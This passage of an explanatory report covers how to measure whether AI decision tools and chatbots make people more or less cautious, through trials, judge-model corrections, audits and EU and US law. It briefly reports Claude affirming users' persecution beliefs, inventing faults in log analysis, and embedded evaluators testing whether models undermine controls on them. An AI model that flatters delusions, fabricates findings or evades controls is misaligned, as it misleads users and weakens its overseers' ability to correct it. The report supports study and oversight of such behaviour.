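| Threshold | Move no one | Move everyone | Staff without software | Staff with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 333 | 267 | 317 |
| 20% | 0 | 250 | 250 | 288 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 0 | −200 | 160 | 130 |

A value of 288 is equivalent to correctly moving 288 patients and making no unnecessary moves. The software is the best option for thresholds between about 13% and 40%. Below that range, moving everyone is best, and above it, staff do better without the software. The same rise from 40% to 55% can therefore be an improvement in one hospital and excessive caution in another with fewer spare beds.

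*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the horizontal axis of a decision curve "preference" and the vertical axis "benefit", because many readers misunderstand the usual labels. A hospital should agree on its range of reasonable thresholds before it sees the results, or it may choose a range that favours the software it has already bought.

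Other measures of accuracy also aren't enough for a doctor to determine which model leads to better decisions. For example, *Decision curve analysis* cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one that was better at ranking patients by risk (0.67 compared with 0.61, where 0.5 is chance) was also partly miscalibrated.

### Trials of systems already in use

| Design | What it compares | What it can measure | Main weakness |
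|---|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | Cases with the output shown and hidden | Changes in decisions and outcomes | Staff may apply what they learned from the output to other cases |
| Staggered introduction | Wards that have the system and wards still waiting for it | Changes in decisions and outcomes | Other things change over time |
| Silent running | Hidden output and later events | Calibration and false alarms | Cannot show influence on staff |
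| Paired versions | The same facts in different words or formats | The effect of framing | No comparison with having no system |

Randomly withholding an AI system's output is a sound way to measure its influence only if nobody can choose which group a case goes into. In Dane County, one clerk assigned the case numbers that determined whether the judge saw the risk scores, and prosecutors could not see or influence the numbering. Cases in which the judge did not see the scores still had them, so Imai and colleagues could compare decisions in the two groups at the same score.

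Assigning whole teams instead of single cases limits how much staff carry over from one group to the other, but it requires many more cases. A hospital that cannot hide the output from individual staff could introduce the software ward by ward in random order. It would then have to separate the software's effect from that of other events in the same months, as the Saudi sepsis trial had to account for the pandemic.

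Silent running, in which staff don't see the software's scores, should happen before launch. After launch, staff act on the scores, which can make accurate predictions look wrong. If the software gives a patient an 80% chance of deteriorating and staff prevent it, the record shows a high score and a patient who stayed well. Someone who checked calibration from those records would wrongly conclude that the software overestimates risk.

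Researchers can test framing without denying anyone the system by giving staff differently worded versions of the same output. Half of the staff might read "12% of patients like this one deteriorate overnight" and the other half "88% of patients like this one stay stable overnight". Both groups have the same information, so any difference in decisions must come from the wording. Researchers would still need to ask some staff for risk estimates, since the wording could change how likely deterioration seems as well as how much it matters.

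### How many cases a trial needs

For random withholding of individual cases, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the intervention rates without and with the output. To detect a rise from 40% to 55%, the invented hospital needs about 170 patients in each group. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, it needs about 1,530, because a third of the difference takes nine times as many cases.

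If the hospital assigns whole teams, it must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per team and *ρ* measures how similar decisions within a team are. With 50 cases per team and a *ρ* of only 0.02, *n* rises from 1,530 to about 3,030.

By the same formula, the preliminary Dane County data, with about 945 cases in each group, could reliably detect only changes of at least 5 or 6 percentage points in the judge's release rate. The finding of almost no average effect therefore doesn't rule out a modest one. Changes in rare harms are even harder to detect. For example, detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group. Separating how much of a change comes from people's estimates of risk and how much from the weight they give it takes more cases than detecting the change itself.

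### Outcomes that nobody sees

Filling in the table of hits and false alarms requires knowing which patients would have deteriorated on an ordinary ward, but the hospital finds this out only for patients who stay there. Courts likewise can't observe what the people they detain would have done if released. Comparing decisions only with recorded outcomes can mislead, because the people officials release are usually those who seemed safest.

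A randomised trial gets round part of this. In their analysis of the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that such a trial can measure the change in the number of wrong decisions even though the total remains unknown. Per 1,000 patients, the invented hospital sees the following on its ordinary wards:

- Without the software, 120 patients deteriorate and 480 stay stable.
- With the software, 60 deteriorate and 390 stay stable.

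Random assignment means that both groups started with about the same number of patients who would stay stable. If 90 fewer of them are on ordinary wards when staff have the software, staff must have needlessly moved 90 more. The hospital can therefore weigh 60 fewer missed deteriorations against 90 more unnecessary moves, and calculate from these figures that the software stops being worthwhile at a threshold of 40%. This calculation works only if the software affects patients solely through the decision to move them. In court, for example, it would fail if judges told defendants their scores and the defendants changed their behavior as a result.

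The same calculation can be applied to the real counts from Dane County. People the judge released on a signature who then committed a new crime made up 22.4% of cases without the printout and 21.3% with it. People released on a signature who did not commit a new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it. If both kinds of mistake count equally, wrong decisions were about 1.7 percentage points less common with the printout. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the printout may have made decisions better or worse.

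Imai and colleagues find out which people a system affects by grouping cases by how they would turn out under each decision, a method known as principal stratification. "Safe" cases would end well whether or not the judge detained the person, "preventable" cases would end badly only if the judge released the person, and "risky" cases would end badly either way. A useful score should make judges stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. The right effect in risky cases depends on how the community weighs the burden of detention.

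Nobody can tell from the records which group a particular person belongs to, but a trial can reveal how decisions changed in each group. If closer monitoring always works, the hospital has no risky cases and the formula for preventable ones is

change in intervention rate = (*A₀* − *A₁*) / *P*,

where *A₀* and *A₁* are the shares of all patients who deteriorate on an ordinary ward without and with the software, and *P* is the share who would do so if nobody intervened. With *P* at 40%, the change is (12% − 6%) / 40%, or 15 percentage points. The matching calculation for safe cases is (48% − 39%) / 60%, also 15 points. The software has therefore made staff readier to move patients who need it and patients who don't, by the same amount.

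A real hospital would not know *P*, but it could work out its limits. Without the software, 120 patients in 1,000 deteriorated and 480 stayed stable, so *P* must be between 12% and 52%. The change is between 12 and 50 percentage points for preventable cases and between 10 and 19 for safe cases. The trial can show that the software made staff more cautious in both groups, but not which group it affected more.

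To get a single figure, Imai and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to the score, the judge's decision is unrelated to how each person would behave. This could easily be false, because a defence lawyer may tell the judge about a job or nearby family that the data omit. The researchers therefore repeat the analysis, allowing unrecorded facts to influence both the decision and the person's behaviour, to see how strong that influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

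They also assume that a harsher decision never makes a bad outcome more likely. They note that this could fail if raising bail money leaves a defendant short of cash and leads them to commit a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues make neither assumption, but they judge every decision by what would happen if the defendant were released on a signature. The same approach in a hospital would count moving a patient as correct even if the patient would deteriorate on any ward and the move did no good.

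### Measuring alarm in the text

For chatbots and summaries, researchers also measure how alarming the text itself is. One way is to compare the risk readers infer from the text with a reference estimate, such as the known frequency of a disease among people with the same symptoms.

Suppose the reference estimate of a risk is 5%, and readers of a chatbot's answer put it at 20%. Their estimate equals odds of 0.25, compared with 0.053 for the reference, so the answer has exaggerated the odds almost fivefold. If readers of another answer put the risk at 1%, that answer has understated the odds about fivefold. This measure gives equal weight to false reassurance and false alarm. Its weakness is the reference estimate, which for many dangers is disputed or spans a wide range.

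Researchers often use a language model as a judge because having people read thousands of answers is slow. They then have to check the judge against human labels. Akbulut and colleagues built a validation set of clear examples that two to five outside experts had labelled for each manipulative technique. The judge found 93.8% of the true cases, and 92.8% of its flags were right. It was much less accurate on difficult examples, but that result is hard to interpret because the researchers chose those examples from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. That set contains no obvious negatives and cannot reveal manipulation that the earlier version missed.

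The human labels were not a firm standard either. On a small sample of difficult responses, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.05 between the experts and lay people. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have. But 0.15 is very low, so the experts and the judge also disagreed about most of what makes a difficult case manipulative.

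Even a good judge gives a biased total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction first published for medical tests in 1978:

corrected share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with 70% specificity wrongly flags 30% of the answers that lack the trait it is checking for. If that judge has 90% sensitivity and flags 30% of a chatbot's answers, false positives account for all the flags, and the estimated share of answers with the trait is (0.30 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.

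Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of human labels. Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers, and its sensitivity is estimated at 90% from 100 alarming examples and its specificity at 95% from 100 ordinary ones. The corrected share is 8.2%, but the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points either way, however many answers the judge classifies. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling 300 ordinary examples instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 2.7 points, while labelling more alarming ones would hardly help. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot sample to decide which kind to label.

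Comparisons between two chatbots can also be misleading, because a judge may make more mistakes with one chatbot's style than with the other's. Suppose 10% of chatbot A's answers are alarming and 6% of chatbot B's are. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for A and 88% for B, perhaps because B uses dramatic headings. The judge will flag about 16.7% of B's answers. If researchers correct that figure with the specificity they measured on A, they get 13.7%, which is higher than A's 10%, and wrongly conclude that B is the more alarming chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real benchmark data and warns that the wrong answer can come with high apparent confidence. Researchers should therefore label examples from each chatbot they compare.

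### Why counting frightening phrases is not enough

Counting frightening phrases, even accurately, does not measure how a text affects people. "This is almost never fatal" contains a frightening word but should reassure the reader, while a calm sentence that gives a risk of 20% instead of 2% contains none. The experiment with age recommendations suggests that a warning's effect also depends on what readers already believe.

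DeepMind's policy conversations showed that a model can use many more manipulative techniques without clearly changing more minds. Counting these techniques is still useful for learning what a model tends to do and whether an update has changed it. Measuring how the text affects people requires an experiment in which they read different versions and then estimate the risk or make a decision.

### The ethics of these experiments

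Randomly withholding an AI tool's output is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps. Showing the output could be more harmful than withholding it if, for example, it leads judges to detain people needlessly. An independent committee should check the trial's results as they come in, and the trial should have a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse. If a hospital already has good evidence that its alarm saves lives, it should compare two versions of the alarm instead of switching it off for some patients.

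McLaughlin and Spiess show in a theoretical model that an algorithm may improve decisions more if it gives no recommendation when it is least certain. In those cases the recommendation carries little information, but an official who goes against it can still be blamed. A trial that hides scores only in borderline cases would test this idea while leaving the clearest warnings in place.

Consent is harder because the judge or nurse using the software can agree to take part, but the defendant or patient, who bears most of the consequences, may not know about the trial. Telling each defendant whether the judge had seen a score could also change how they behave, which would undermine the comparison. An ethics board can approve a trial without individual consent if the added risk is small, and the court or hospital can still announce the trial publicly.

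Experiments that frighten people need different safeguards. Akbulut and colleagues worked under a review board chaired by independent academics and kept the stakes small. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had been false, then had to pass a quiz on it. The researchers tested more aggressive instructions only on simulated users. These limits are reasonable, but because of them the study provides little evidence about how people respond to a chatbot that makes them fear for their lives.

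A study that gives participants false reassurance should also end with accurate advice, even though the reassurance upsets nobody at the time. A participant who reads that chest pain is usually harmless may remember it months later.

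## Auditing deployed systems and the law that applies

A trial could show that the hypothetical hospital's software raised transfers from 40% to 55%, but nobody would have to act on the result. An audit compares the measurement with a standard the organisation agreed in advance. The auditor needs to be independent of the people who built or bought the system and to have access to its records. Someone also needs the power to order a change when the system fails to meet the standard.

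### An audit of a benefits office

A benefits office that handles 10,000 claims a month could use a language model to read each file and summarise the risk that the claim is wrong, through fraud or honest error. A caseworker would then pay the claim or hold it for checks. Holding the claim is the precaution, and much of the harm it causes falls on claimants who were owed the money. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

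The audit starts with the level of caution the office intends. Suppose a wrong payment loses 1,000 on average, and a hold costs 50 in staff time and causes a delay that the office values at 150. Holding a payment is then worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 200 / 1,000, or 20%. If the office counted only its own staff time, this threshold would be 5%. How much weight to give the delay is a political choice, so a senior official should sign off on it in advance.

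The office then has to record enough to reconstruct each decision: the model version and its instructions, the documents it received, the summary as the caseworker saw it, the decision, and the result of any later check. To give the auditor a permanent comparison group, the system hides the summary for a random 1,000 claims a month, and the caseworker decides those claims from the file alone.

The office checks only the claims it holds, so the auditor also checks a random sample of paid claims. If caseworkers hold 12% of claims and a fifth of those claims contain errors, they catch 24 incorrect claims in every 1,000. If 3% of paid claims also contain errors, the office pays about 26 incorrect claims in every 1,000 it receives. An audit of held claims alone could find needless delays but would not detect those 26.

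Next, the auditor tests the wording. The auditor has the model summarise the same closed file several times, with the documents in a different order each time, to see whether a missed appointment sounds worse when it comes first. Caseworkers also judge closed files with randomly assigned summaries that give either the chance of an error or the chance that the claim is correct. The test uses closed files so that it doesn't delay anyone's payments. Detecting a rise in holds from 12% to 17% takes about 775 decisions for each version.

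The office also needs a rule for when to investigate. It could do so whenever the share of claims held with the summary differs from the share held without it by more than 3 percentage points in either direction. If the summary had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 15 years. In an office with 2,000 claims a month and a comparison group of 200, it would occur about one month in five, so a small office should pool several months of data.

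Suppose the vendor updates the model and the share of claims held rises from 12% to 16%. For every 1,000 claims, the 40 extra holds cost 8,000. If they catch 12 more wrong claims, they save 12,000 and the update is an improvement. If they catch only 4, they save 4,000 and the office has become too cautious by its own standard. The rise in holds would probably show within a month, but learning whether it was worthwhile could take about a year, because the number of wrong claims caught per 1,000 varies by chance by about 5 either way. The office should decide beforehand whether to return to the old model while it waits.

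The auditor's report should go to the official who set the threshold and to the public. It should cover needless holds and missed errors, and list any records the auditor asked for but did not get. The auditor has to repeat the audit after each model update. A vendor can change the model without changing anything on the caseworker's screen, so the contract should require notice of model changes, and the office should run the old and new versions on the same closed files before it switches.

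### Four kinds of access

The benefits office owns its records. Most chatbots and feeds belong to companies that decide what outsiders can see.

| Access | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | How answers change when one detail of a question changes | How real users react |
| Conversations donated by users | What people ask and what the chatbot tells them | People who would not volunteer, and what users did next |
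| Company logs | Rare problems among millions of conversations | Decisions outside the chat, and any customers the company leaves out |
| Evaluators placed inside the company | Unreleased models, training data and internal tests | Users' conversations, if the company keeps them off limits |

None of these records both the advice and the decision that follows it, so an auditor measuring influence has to combine one of them with a survey or an experiment. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the AI Observatory, a project that pools real AI conversations so researchers don't have to rely on companies' reports about their own products. The project's co-lead, Anka Reuel, says no independent source exists to corroborate those reports.

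### What usage logs have shown

The largest published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves.

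About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than in those about software development (below 1%). Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its model on user ratings could make the problem worse.

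Rates this low depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly rated only 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce the whole figure. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that a human had not rated severe.

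Some of the findings are clearly about danger. In one group of conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being watched or persecuted, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The most common distortion of reality was agreeing with what the user already believed, followed by giving precise answers to questions nobody can answer precisely.

However, the study did not measure perceived risk or caution. Its scale would give a false alarm about a lump the same rating as a false reassurance about it. It would probably also miss a conversation that was accurate throughout but left the user giving far more weight to a remote danger. The researchers saw single conversations, so they knew what a user did next only if the user mentioned it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and they consider this figure a lower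 bound.

Outside researchers have since studied Claude's logs too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each chose questions to ask about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the teams saw only the totals and descriptions of groups. They were free to publish results that embarrassed the company. They studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves programmers, but not how it affects risk perception.

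The same tool could count how often Claude recommends a precaution, but the count would need care. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The pilot also excluded business customers and software connected directly to the model, which is how a benefits office would normally use Claude.

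### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR cannot access customer data, so it can examine the model and the company's safety practices but cannot see how Claude's advice affects the people who receive it.

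OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people studied whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, limits the first assessments to models "during training and internal use".

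The fourth project comes closest to examining influence on users. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. The review could show whether those tests detect a model that frightens people into decisions. It will not measure whether a model makes people more or less cautious, which can happen without manipulation.

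These arrangements fall short of an audit in other ways. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets further access when it asks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms are still better than some earlier ones, such as those for METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the published report.

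The evaluators can publish what they find but cannot order a change. Transluce will also give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### What EU law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else.

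A chatbot that invents a bank collapse to make a customer hand over their savings would probably meet all these conditions. The benefits office's summaries would not, because nobody used a manipulative technique on the caseworker, even though a claimant who loses a home because of a held payment suffers significant harm. The significant-harm condition also excludes small effects. A chatbot that leads millions of people to pay for one needless test each may do a lot of damage in total without seriously harming any of them.

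Article 14 is more relevant to the office's problem. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A system that only does preparatory work for a decision can be exempt, unless it profiles people. A vendor might claim this exemption for a system that writes summaries, but summarizing someone's fraud risk probably counts as profiling.

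The Act scheduled these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the benefits office or its vendor.

Even once it applies, Article 14 will address only part of the influence described in earlier sections. It mentions excessive reliance, but not the habit of ignoring alarms after false ones or a change in how much weight people give to risk. Awareness may also be a weak remedy, because Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice this change in themselves.

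Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since 2 August 2025 to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This could cover a campaign to start a bank run, but probably not a model's unplanned tendency to recommend medical tests.

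The code also calls for outside evaluators to test models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not define the "appropriate" access they should be given, and propose a common scheme for describing levels of access.

The Digital Services Act, which is fully in force, is the main law that applies to feeds. Once the Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its provider must assess each year whether the service, including its ranking algorithms, threatens things such as public health, public security or users' mental well-being. The provider must also pay for a yearly independent audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the provider has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it will not.

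This is the closest equivalent in EU law to the audit of the benefits office, since it includes a standard, an outside auditor, records and a duty to respond. But the auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, and none of those duties covers how dangerous users think things are. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, although the law limits what other business they can do together.

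The Act's rules on data may be more useful to researchers. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. A team could, for example, check whether a ranking algorithm shows people more alarming posts about a virus than a chronological feed would. The right doesn't extend to experiments on users, so the team would learn what people saw but not how it changed their judgment. In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

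### Canada and the United States

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a Canadian requirement that a human make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system could have a high impact. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI. Monitoring after launch could reveal that a benefits office had begun to hold more claims. But "high-impact" covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision, and an agency could argue that a system's summary is only background reading.

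### Does human oversight protect anyone?

Most of these rules rely on a person to correct the system. Green, who also co-wrote the detention and loan experiments, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. London police, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

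Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that risk scores were imperfect but allowed them in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool by pointing to staff discretion. If a caseworker then misses one of the tool's errors, the vendor and the agency can blame the caseworker, who had little chance of catching it.

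He would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

People do sometimes provide the protection. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's workers caught many wrong scores, and the later analysis of the Dane County trial found that following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. Green's evidence that judges override algorithms "in detrimental ways" also depends partly on the standard used to evaluate their decisions. Overriding recommendations to release people means more people are detained, but whether that is a mistake depends on the risk they posed and how much caution the community wants.

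EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green warned that an agency could avoid this rule by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Having a person sign off at the end therefore does not always exempt a decision from the rule.

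These replies show that oversight can work in some places, but they don't refute Green's main demand, that an agency should have to show that oversight works in its own setting. His proposal also has a weakness. Approval before launch cannot catch a change introduced by a model update a year later, so an agency would need repeated audits as well as approval.

### A change that nobody decided

After the update at the benefits office, every summary is accurate and uses no manipulative technique, and a trained caseworker who knows about automation bias makes each decision. The new version merely puts the reasons for doubt first, and the office now holds 16% of claims instead of 12%. Every month, 400 more people wait for payment. If the extra holds catch only 4 wrong claims per 1,000 handled, about 360 of those people were owed the money.

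If a minister had proposed holding a third more claims, someone would have had to defend the idea, but nobody proposed this increase. ICE's removal of the release recommendation from its software had a similar effect on detention, though officials chose to make that change. An update can also have the opposite effect if it puts the reassuring facts first and more wrong claims go through.

None of the laws described here requires an agency to state how cautious it intends to be, or to check whether new software has changed how cautious it is. Such a change can be detected only by comparing the office's decisions with and without the summary and judging them against a written threshold. Accuracy tests would not reveal it, and neither would a review of individual cases, because each hold looks reasonable on its own.
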